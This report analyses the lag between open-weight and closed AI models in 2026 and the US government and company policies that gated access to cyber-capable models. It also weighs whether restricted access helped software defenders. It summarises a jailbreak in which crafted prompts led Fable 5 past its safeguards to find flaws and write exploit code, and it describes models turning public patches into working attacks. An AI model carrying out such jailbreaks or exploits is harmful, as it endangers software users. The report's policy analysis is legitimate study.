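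Private tests may overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a given score by luck.

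Even so, the longer figure is probably the better guide to what people can do with open models on unfamiliar work. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, finds them far behind on a few benchmarks unlike their training and surprisingly strong on many others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found longer lags than the popular indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but CAISI (2026) judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.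 These results suggest a lag of roughly four months on familiar tests and six to eight on unfamiliar ones.

### The time before release

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public, or at best from when its developer announces it, but insiders get access earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same general capability, on 9 June, 15 weeks after the staff got Mythos Preview.

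Some delays have been shorter and others longer. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone 13 days later. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later. Developers of open models also delay releases. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to work on security.

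Insiders' lead over people who use only open-weight models is the time between internal access and public release plus the time an open-weight model then takes to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Fable 5.1's public release by two months. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 for 6 to 15 weeks before its release, a guess based on the Mythos case, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged their access by three and a half to five and a half months.

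These few cases probably understate the usual delay. Outsiders learn how long a company held a model only if the company eventually announces it, so the average leaves out models that are still secret, even if they have been held for years. Epoch AI also leaves out any model without enough public test results, and notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

### From a lag to a gap

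A short formula shows how much the leaders' rate of progress matters for the gap. Suppose the best model's capability doubles every *d* months. During a lag of *L* months it doubles *L/d* times, so the ratio between the leading model and the public's is

2^(*L/d*).

A leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles once a year, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. When the doubling time halves, the lag must also halve to keep this ratio constant.

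The formula requires a measure of capability for which "twice as much" is meaningful, such as the *time horizon* used by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months and that open models trail by 4.4 months. The ratio of closed to open models' horizons is then 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. With the four-month doubling time that some analysts prefer, it would be about 2.1.

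Even if the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can handle stays constant, the absolute difference can grow. At a ratio of 2, closed models might handle 12-hour tasks when open models handle 6-hour tasks. After both lengths double three times, they are 96 and 48 hours, and the difference has grown from 6 hours to 48, more than a standard working week.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up enough to widen the ratio. *On Kimi K3* argues that Chinese models are fewer months behind than they used to be, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's general index doesn't obviously support this, since the gap was 7 points when the lag was three months and 8 points when it was four. But nobody knows how much practical ability an index point represents, or whether it represents the same amount at 160 as at 130.

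In the AI Futures forecasts that Nardo tabulated, the amount of progress made each month increases greatly. The second and third columns show how many times faster each model makes software research, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Model three months older | Ratio | Time for the factor to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 | 6 months |
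| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 4 weeks |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 3 weeks |

In May 2029, a team with the best model would do in a month what would take a team with a three-month-old model 20 months. With a six-month lag, the ratios would be about 1.9, 25 and 190, so doubling the lag far more than doubles the slowdown.

These numbers come from a forecasting model, and Nardo marked the older-model figures for June 2028 as guesses. The dates are already outdated, because the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The ratios depend on how steeply AI accelerates its own development, not on the dates. If experiments, chips or human decisions hold research back, the ratio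 could stay near 2 for years.

### When the lag stops mattering

A better AI model gains little on a task that an older one already does well. In statistical models like the one behind Epoch AI's index, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the AI model's capability minus the task's difficulty, in suitable units. Two AI models one unit apart would succeed 98% and 95% of the time on an easy task (*x* = 4 and 3), but 62% and 38% of the time on a task of medium difficulty (*x* = 0.5 and −0.5). On a very hard task, both would nearly always fail.

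Mozilla argues that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks under eight hours, and that neither will for tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. But for a lot of everyday work, either kind of model will do. Once a model can reliably translate a letter or tidy a spreadsheet, a person loses almost nothing by using last year's version.

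Saturated tests can also make the lag look smaller than it is. When every good model scores near the top of a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and an open model seems to have caught up. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore uses a different set of tests for each period.

Long jobs made of many easy steps and competitive work are both slow to saturate. If the models in the example above must complete 20 easy steps in a row, their chances of finishing are 70% and 38%, so a difference of three percentage points on each step becomes a large difference overall. In competitive work, an attacker's software or a rival's trading strategy improves along with the best models, so a defender or trader using last year's model can fall behind even though that model works as well as before. A lasting gap in access would therefore disadvantage the public least in routine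 services and most in competition with people who have privileged access.

### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

So far, the forces widening and narrowing the gap have roughly balanced. *Prediction*, a June 2026 post by the AI vendor Doubleword, found that the average open-weight lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. But the lag on one index was falling so fast that the post forecast it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on a related index. Mozilla estimates that the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Doubleword's failed forecast is a reason for caution about this projection too.

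Open releases shorten the lag the most, and they depend on a few companies' decisions. Most of the leading companies are Chinese, though Ergo shows that an American company will still publish a strong model. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. Stealing a model's weights could eliminate the lag for the thief, but it would do so for everyone else only if the thief published them.

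As costs fall, more people can run published models. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. AISI paid about $85 for a long attack run with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

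The largest models, by contrast, give no new capability to people who can download them but can't afford to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, so few people own hardware that can run it. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge, more than named any other. DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026.

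Distillation may explain part of the followers' speed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that Chinese developers' scores on one index have risen faster than American developers' scores since about autumn 2025, despite less computing power. It suggests that distillation is one cause, but also that following is easier than leading and that developers may train for the index. If distillation matters much, banning it and restricting access to the best models would lengthen the lag. The measurements so far come from a period when the leaders sold access to nearly all their models, so they probably underestimate how far the public would lag if privileged access became lasting.

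Measurements of the lag could become misleading just as the lag grew. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models and publishing scores for them, Epoch AI's data would show no further progress in closed models. As open models kept improving, the measured gap would shrink while the real one widened.

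## Who got the strongest models in 2026

At the start of April 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their best models. By the end of June, the US government was approving customers, and Anthropic's newest public model had been offline for two weeks on government orders. By December, the public usually got new models within days of the first outside users getting them, but users still had to be vetted to use the models' full hacking and biology capabilities.

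### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software using the model. Leicht noted that the first published list of members contained only American companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, other organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. In early June, the company expanded the programme to more than 200 companies and governments, but it was still working on a formal procedure for choosing members.

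OpenAI ran a similar scheme, giving vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Both companies said they were keeping hacking tools away from criminals, though Axios pointed out that selective access also let them make money from models they considered too risky to sell to everyone.

OpenAI had already given partners early access to a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use such language models for propaganda. The RUSI commentary, by Louise Marie Hurel, therefore treats Glasswing as consolidating an old practice. She sees the government's request for first access as the newer development.

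### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking skills. It works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold on it.
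2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
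4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The privileged tier could therefore become quite broad.

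Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a delay before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have a model before the public does, so a developer could follow every step and still limit a model to partners for a year.

The order also gives outsiders little basis for a challenge. The threshold is classified, so a company that fails to become a partner can't show that officials misapplied it. Under a closing clause, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, but they matter more in one that helps decide which firms get a valuable product first.

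The bar on licensing also does not protect developers from licensing requirements under other laws. It only prevents the order's section on frontier models from being read as authority to require licences, and another clause preserves departments' existing authority. The Commerce Department used that authority ten days later.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

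*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the letter's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawyers cited no earlier case in which the government had enforced export controls against the use of a running AI model rather than against chip shipments or transfers of weights. The government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

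Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 found several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

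Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also present, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He said almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

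The Commerce Department published no criteria for the decision. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Without a published standard to check Fable 5 against, outsiders could not tell whether the Commerce Department's decision was based on security or politics.

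The privileged tier got its model back first. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Constantin (2026) noted in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned after 14 days, while the safer Fable 5 returned after 19, on 1 July. This order makes sense if officials trusted the approved institutions more than they trusted the safeguards.

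Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government got more access than before. Anthropic promised to let it test both models and safeguards earlier, give it computing power for its research, and share reports on hackers with it before publishing them.

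### OpenAI's approved customers

On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to about 20 customers, whom it did not name publicly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company shared customer names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week and to release the model generally within weeks.

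OpenAI said it had voluntarily agreed to the administration's request for a delay because this was the best path to a wide release, though it did not want such approval to become the norm. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, which left it below OpenAI's own critical threshold for cyber risk.

The order's framework did not yet exist, so OpenAI and its customers had no rules to consult. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics told Fortune that a firm left off the list had no legal recourse. That may overstate the law, since nobody had tested it in court, but applicants had no published procedure to follow.

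Sources disagreed about whether the government was approving access to new models. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people in reporting that the administration was now dictating which companies could use them, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the story. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be literally true, since a company that needs the government's goodwill may treat official feedback on a list of names as a decision.

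### The unpublished framework and the trusted-partner list

The administration finished its framework on 1 August, the last day of the order's 60-day deadline. It then showed the document to selected technology companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), it largely left smaller firms and developers of open models out of those conversations. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. They argued that secrecy helps the largest developers, who know what the reviewers want, while others have to guess. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

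The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This could distort measurements of the open-weight lag, which start from a closed model's public release. If vetting delays only closed models, the measured lag will shrink even though open models are no better.

The government's "trusted partner" programme carries out step four of the order. The Information called membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. The order says officials should help organisations such as rural hospitals, but these hospitals can't read the benchmark that determines which models are covered, and in September they still couldn't read the framework for reviewing those models.

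Companies that have been through the review have said little about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government. He declined to give details when Fortune (2026) pressed him, saying he did not want to misstate how the process worked.

### Access at the end of 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. Under the right conditions, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI still planned a much faster release than Anthropic's in the spring. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, which serves security teams, got Astra first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only certain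 partners got access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Anthropic moved towards formal applications. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for finding and fixing software flaws, and said it would expand its Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October it merged Glasswing into that programme. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes three levels:

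- *Defense Access* covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
- *Red Team Access* covers attacks that a client has agreed to, as a test of its defences. Only organisations can apply.
- *Specialized Access* is the highest level and has the fewest blocks.

All three levels include Mythos models. Higher levels have stricter identity checks and security requirements, and members at every level must let Anthropic retain data about their use. The programme comes closer to published, graded criteria than anything else in the 2026 record. But Anthropic writes the rules and judges the applications, and it can change the rules or its decisions.

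Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, at the same price as Fable 5.2. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, applicants can get it through the cyber programme or a similar one for the life sciences, and large business customers can also access it through Claude Security. Companies cannot get it for general office or software work. The public-sector security teams that joined on 30 November use an Amazon cloud region for government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), this is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to US arms-export rules.

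### Which gaps closed

The public's wait for general capability became much shorter during the year. The table leaves out the restricted cyber and biology skills.

| Episode | Who chose the users | Published criteria | Public's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | A stated purpose, but no formal entry procedure | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off, 12 June | Commerce Department | None | 19 days, until Fable 5 returned |
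| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI, with government feedback on names | None | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI, after testing with the government | OpenAI's own risk threshold, but no account of the government's tests | Days, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic | Eligible uses, with requirements that rise by level | None, because Fable 5.2 came out the same day |

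The public had less access in the spring than the first two rows suggest. It could use a model of Mythos Preview's class on about three of the 85 days between that model's announcement and Fable 5's return.

The gap in restricted fields has not closed. Eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, ordinary customers still cannot buy its hacking skills from Anthropic, though open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 provide some of them. No company or official has said what would end the restriction. Unlike a delay for testing, which ends with the test, a rule that limits a skill to vetted users can continue through any number of new models.

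The companies also still get early access to their own models. OpenAI wrote that its staff had Astra for weeks before the launch, so employees had it before even the first partners. The government may also get access at that stage, because the order invites developers to submit models they are still building.

Eight months are too few to establish a trend, and the delays may have shortened partly because an improvised period ended. They could lengthen again if another model alarmed officials as Mythos Preview did, and the powers used in June are still available.

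### Users outside the United States

American and foreign customers lost and regained Fable 5 on the same days, but their access to the less restricted models differed. The clearance of 26 June covered only American institutions, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. According to the Korean forum's summary, only some verified American organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1, before the October changes. A foreign bank and an American bank with the same security problem could therefore have had different tools for months.

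The June shutdown interrupted businesses in allied countries in the middle of their work. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that an administrative order can withdraw a foreign-run model at any time, without notice and usually without compensation under the customer's contract. The usual plans for a supplier's failure don't help, because the supplier is working normally but the law forbids it to serve the customer. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

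Some governments want their own models. The European Commission has proposed a package on technological sovereignty, and a British industry group plans what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can build one. They estimate that the cost of leading models is growing by two to three and a half times a year, and say that the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They recommend more modest measures, including agreements that guarantee access, domestic computers to run models developed by others, regional cooperation, and open-weight models as a fallback. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. But China could also restrict its companies' future releases, so a country that used Chinese models to reduce its dependence on the United States would still depend on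 a foreign government for newer ones.

Before the June order, Leicht proposed that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If the access stopped, the allies would cut the power, leaving the companies with expensive idle buildings. The Fable episode shows a weakness in this plan, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden Lutnick's letter. Leicht answers that companies with so much to lose would lobby their government against such orders. That might deter a restriction imposed as a bargaining tactic, but it would probably do less against one that officials believed necessary for national security.

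Attempts to control access may eventually encourage others to build alternatives. Europe built the Galileo navigation satellites partly because the United States could deny its allies GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same with AI, where promises of access are harder to believe because private companies own the models. If the United States keeps restricting access to its strongest models, several other countries might build their own and withhold them from their own publics.

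### Proposals for published criteria

In the RUSI commentary, Hurel accepts that vetting experts and releasing models in stages can be reasonable, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. Her main comparison is with the European Union. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model, but its powers are set out in a public statute, while the American order relies on a threshold that outsiders cannot see.

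Besides exclusion, she warns of *capture*, meaning that governments could shape what AI companies offer. A company that negotiates alone, especially one the Pentagon has just labelled a risk, has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. A shared standard would give all the companies the same basis for negotiating. Anthropic's promises to the government at the end of the Fable shutdown are consistent with this worry but don't prove it, since the company says some of them continue nearly two years of joint testing.

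Hurel would begin with a small set of public rules on what triggers a review and how a trusted partner qualifies, and leave formal standards for later. She would also apply old information security principles to the government's own access, so that officials get only the access the review needs, for a limited time, and the developer can end it. The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, which may be the minimum for a proper test or merely the number the parties could agree on.

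Anthropic also called for a durable, transparent process and for regulation that treats all leading developers equally. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, and a government that had adopted the scale would have had to explain why it acted anyway. However, because the companies drafting the scale want their models on sale, someone independent would need to help choose the cut-off points.

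*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes the most complete scheme. Independent public bodies would sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, for research and development, and for the most powerful systems, and publish the evidence that each tier requires. They would judge a system's capability, its autonomy, the damage possible in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The strictest judgement would decide the tier. Anyone could use the lowest tier, even anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the highest, and all their use would be recorded.

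These rules would be far clearer than those of 2026, but they could also be much more restrictive. Fable 5 has nearly all the general ability of Mythos 5, so its capability would probably put it in the top tier. Toh and Jain allow good safeguards to ease the conditions within a tier but not to move a system to a lower one. Read literally, their scheme would take Fable 5 away from the ordinary customers who can buy it today.

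## Whether restricted access protected people in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity provides the strongest argument for a privileged tier. A model that can find flaws in a web browser can help the browser's maker repair them, but it can also help criminals exploit them. If the maker gets the model some months earlier, it may repair the flaws before criminals can use the model to find them.

### What has to happen before release

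The head start works only if five things happen in order:

1. A defender finds a flaw with the restricted model and confirms that it is real.
2. The defender reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. They write a fix, called a *patch*.
4. Users install the patch.
5. Only then does anyone release the capability to the public.

A head start of *H* months protects users from a particular flaw if the first four steps together take less than *H* months. The software industry's conventions can take up most of a short lead. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people who find a flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. If the patch arrives on the 90th day and users have another 45 days to install it, the process takes four and a half months. Mythos Preview's lead in building complete *exploits* (working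 attack code) lasted only about five months, until GLM-5.3.

Delay is most dangerous between the third and fourth steps. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who haven't installed it are in more danger than before. Security researchers call this period the *patch gap*. The privileged tier can't control the fifth step, because another developer can release a comparable model at any time.

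### What selected partners found and fixed

In the first month of Project Glasswing, the 50 or so organisations that Anthropic had chosen found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the model and the company's better techniques for steering models and filtering their results.

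By October, Anthropic put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick, notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, and those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records.

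Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, quoted Anthropic's dashboard figures for reports and patches in May, and KIberblick checked them again in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
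| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick found that VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had used a narrower category that omits many patches maintainers had released. The count of 629 is the better measure of protection, since a patch helps users regardless of its category in Anthropic's ledger. Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

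Human review limits how quickly flaws found by AI can be fixed. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly, and others disputed how serious the flaws were. Volunteers at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Checking findings carefully before reporting them helps, but it greatly reduces the number of reports. In a trial described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

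Repairs went faster when the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code. In the three weeks before 22 May, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that having staff to make repairs mattered at least as much as access to the restricted model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has both, later announced more than 18,000 fixes to its own systems.

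### From a published patch to a working attack

To test how dangerous the patch gap had become, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent patches and asked it to attack the flaws they fixed. The model built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. From a set of 21 patches for Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight exploits that took full control of the system. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model's first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and its slowest full exploit took 5.7 hours. Companies often need much longer to install a patch because they have to test that it won't crash their systems and schedule downtime.

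By October, attackers no longer needed a restricted model to exploit flaws revealed by public security fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's results with GLM-5.3. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user could lose files or saved passwords just by opening a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates weekly.

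The $1,000 figure excludes most of the research cost, which exceeded $100,000 for Firefox alone. Attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the team had spent about $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

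Still, Firefox had benefited from early access as much as almost any program. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, and by early November a restricted OpenAI model had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Half a year of this work removed many exploitable flaws, but an open-weight model could still find one.

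### Attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency for cyber defence, saw record numbers of patches before it saw more attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month.

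On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so for now defenders can detect them easily.

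According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. One of its examples is a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but an AI tool can now find in minutes. Project Glasswing was meant to find unknown flaws in important software, so it offered little protection against this kind of neglect. Restricting Mythos didn't stop these attackers either, because they already had models capable enough to carry out the attacks.

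Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have exploited two. Defenders may have patched most of the flaws in time, or few may ever have been useful to attackers. The count doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it omits attacks that nobody noticed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed. A burst of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view but admitted to being nervous about it. However, unlike an April release of Mythos's weights, GLM-5.3 arrived after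 months of unusually heavy patching, so any calm that followed may have been partly a result of that head start.

### Defenders without access

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that restricted access burdens defenders who weren't selected for access, while attackers use other models. It cites a test by the security company Aisle, which gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. All eight detected the flaw, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the units of text that models process. R Street also argues that equal access favours defenders because a bank, for example, can scan its private code, which an attacker usually can't see, and can fix a flaw permanently.

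Aisle's test was easier than the job Mythos had done, because the models didn't have to search a whole operating system for the right piece of code. Detecting a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. In July, British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. At that point, restricting the closed models' hacking skills still denied attackers a capability that Kimi K3 lacked. There is also a tension in R Street's argument, because if cheap open models are as good as it suggests, defenders who weren't selected for access can use them too and lose less from the restriction.

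Restricted access does limit the help that defenders without approval can get from a model. In one test of attack scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 tasks for users outside Anthropic's verification programme and 46 for members at the Defense Access level. At the Red Team level, it blocked none and completed 34. Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used the open model GLM-5.3. A small security firm without approval may therefore have to test its clients' defences with the same open model that criminals use.

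Supporters of early access accept part of the objection. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) call wider access for critical infrastructure operators an important first step. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher there, adds that a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't become safer just because it has a powerful model. It also needs tools that fit its work, realistic tests and technical staff to help. Another IAPS researcher, Theo Bearman, wants the government to use new models for defence during its own early-access period of up to 30 days.

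The same difficulty weakens R Street's remedy of general release, because attackers could use the model well and the hospital couldn't. IAPS's approach is better for such organisations if somebody pays for the help, but it is an argument for reaching more defenders early, not for continuing the restriction after they have had early access.
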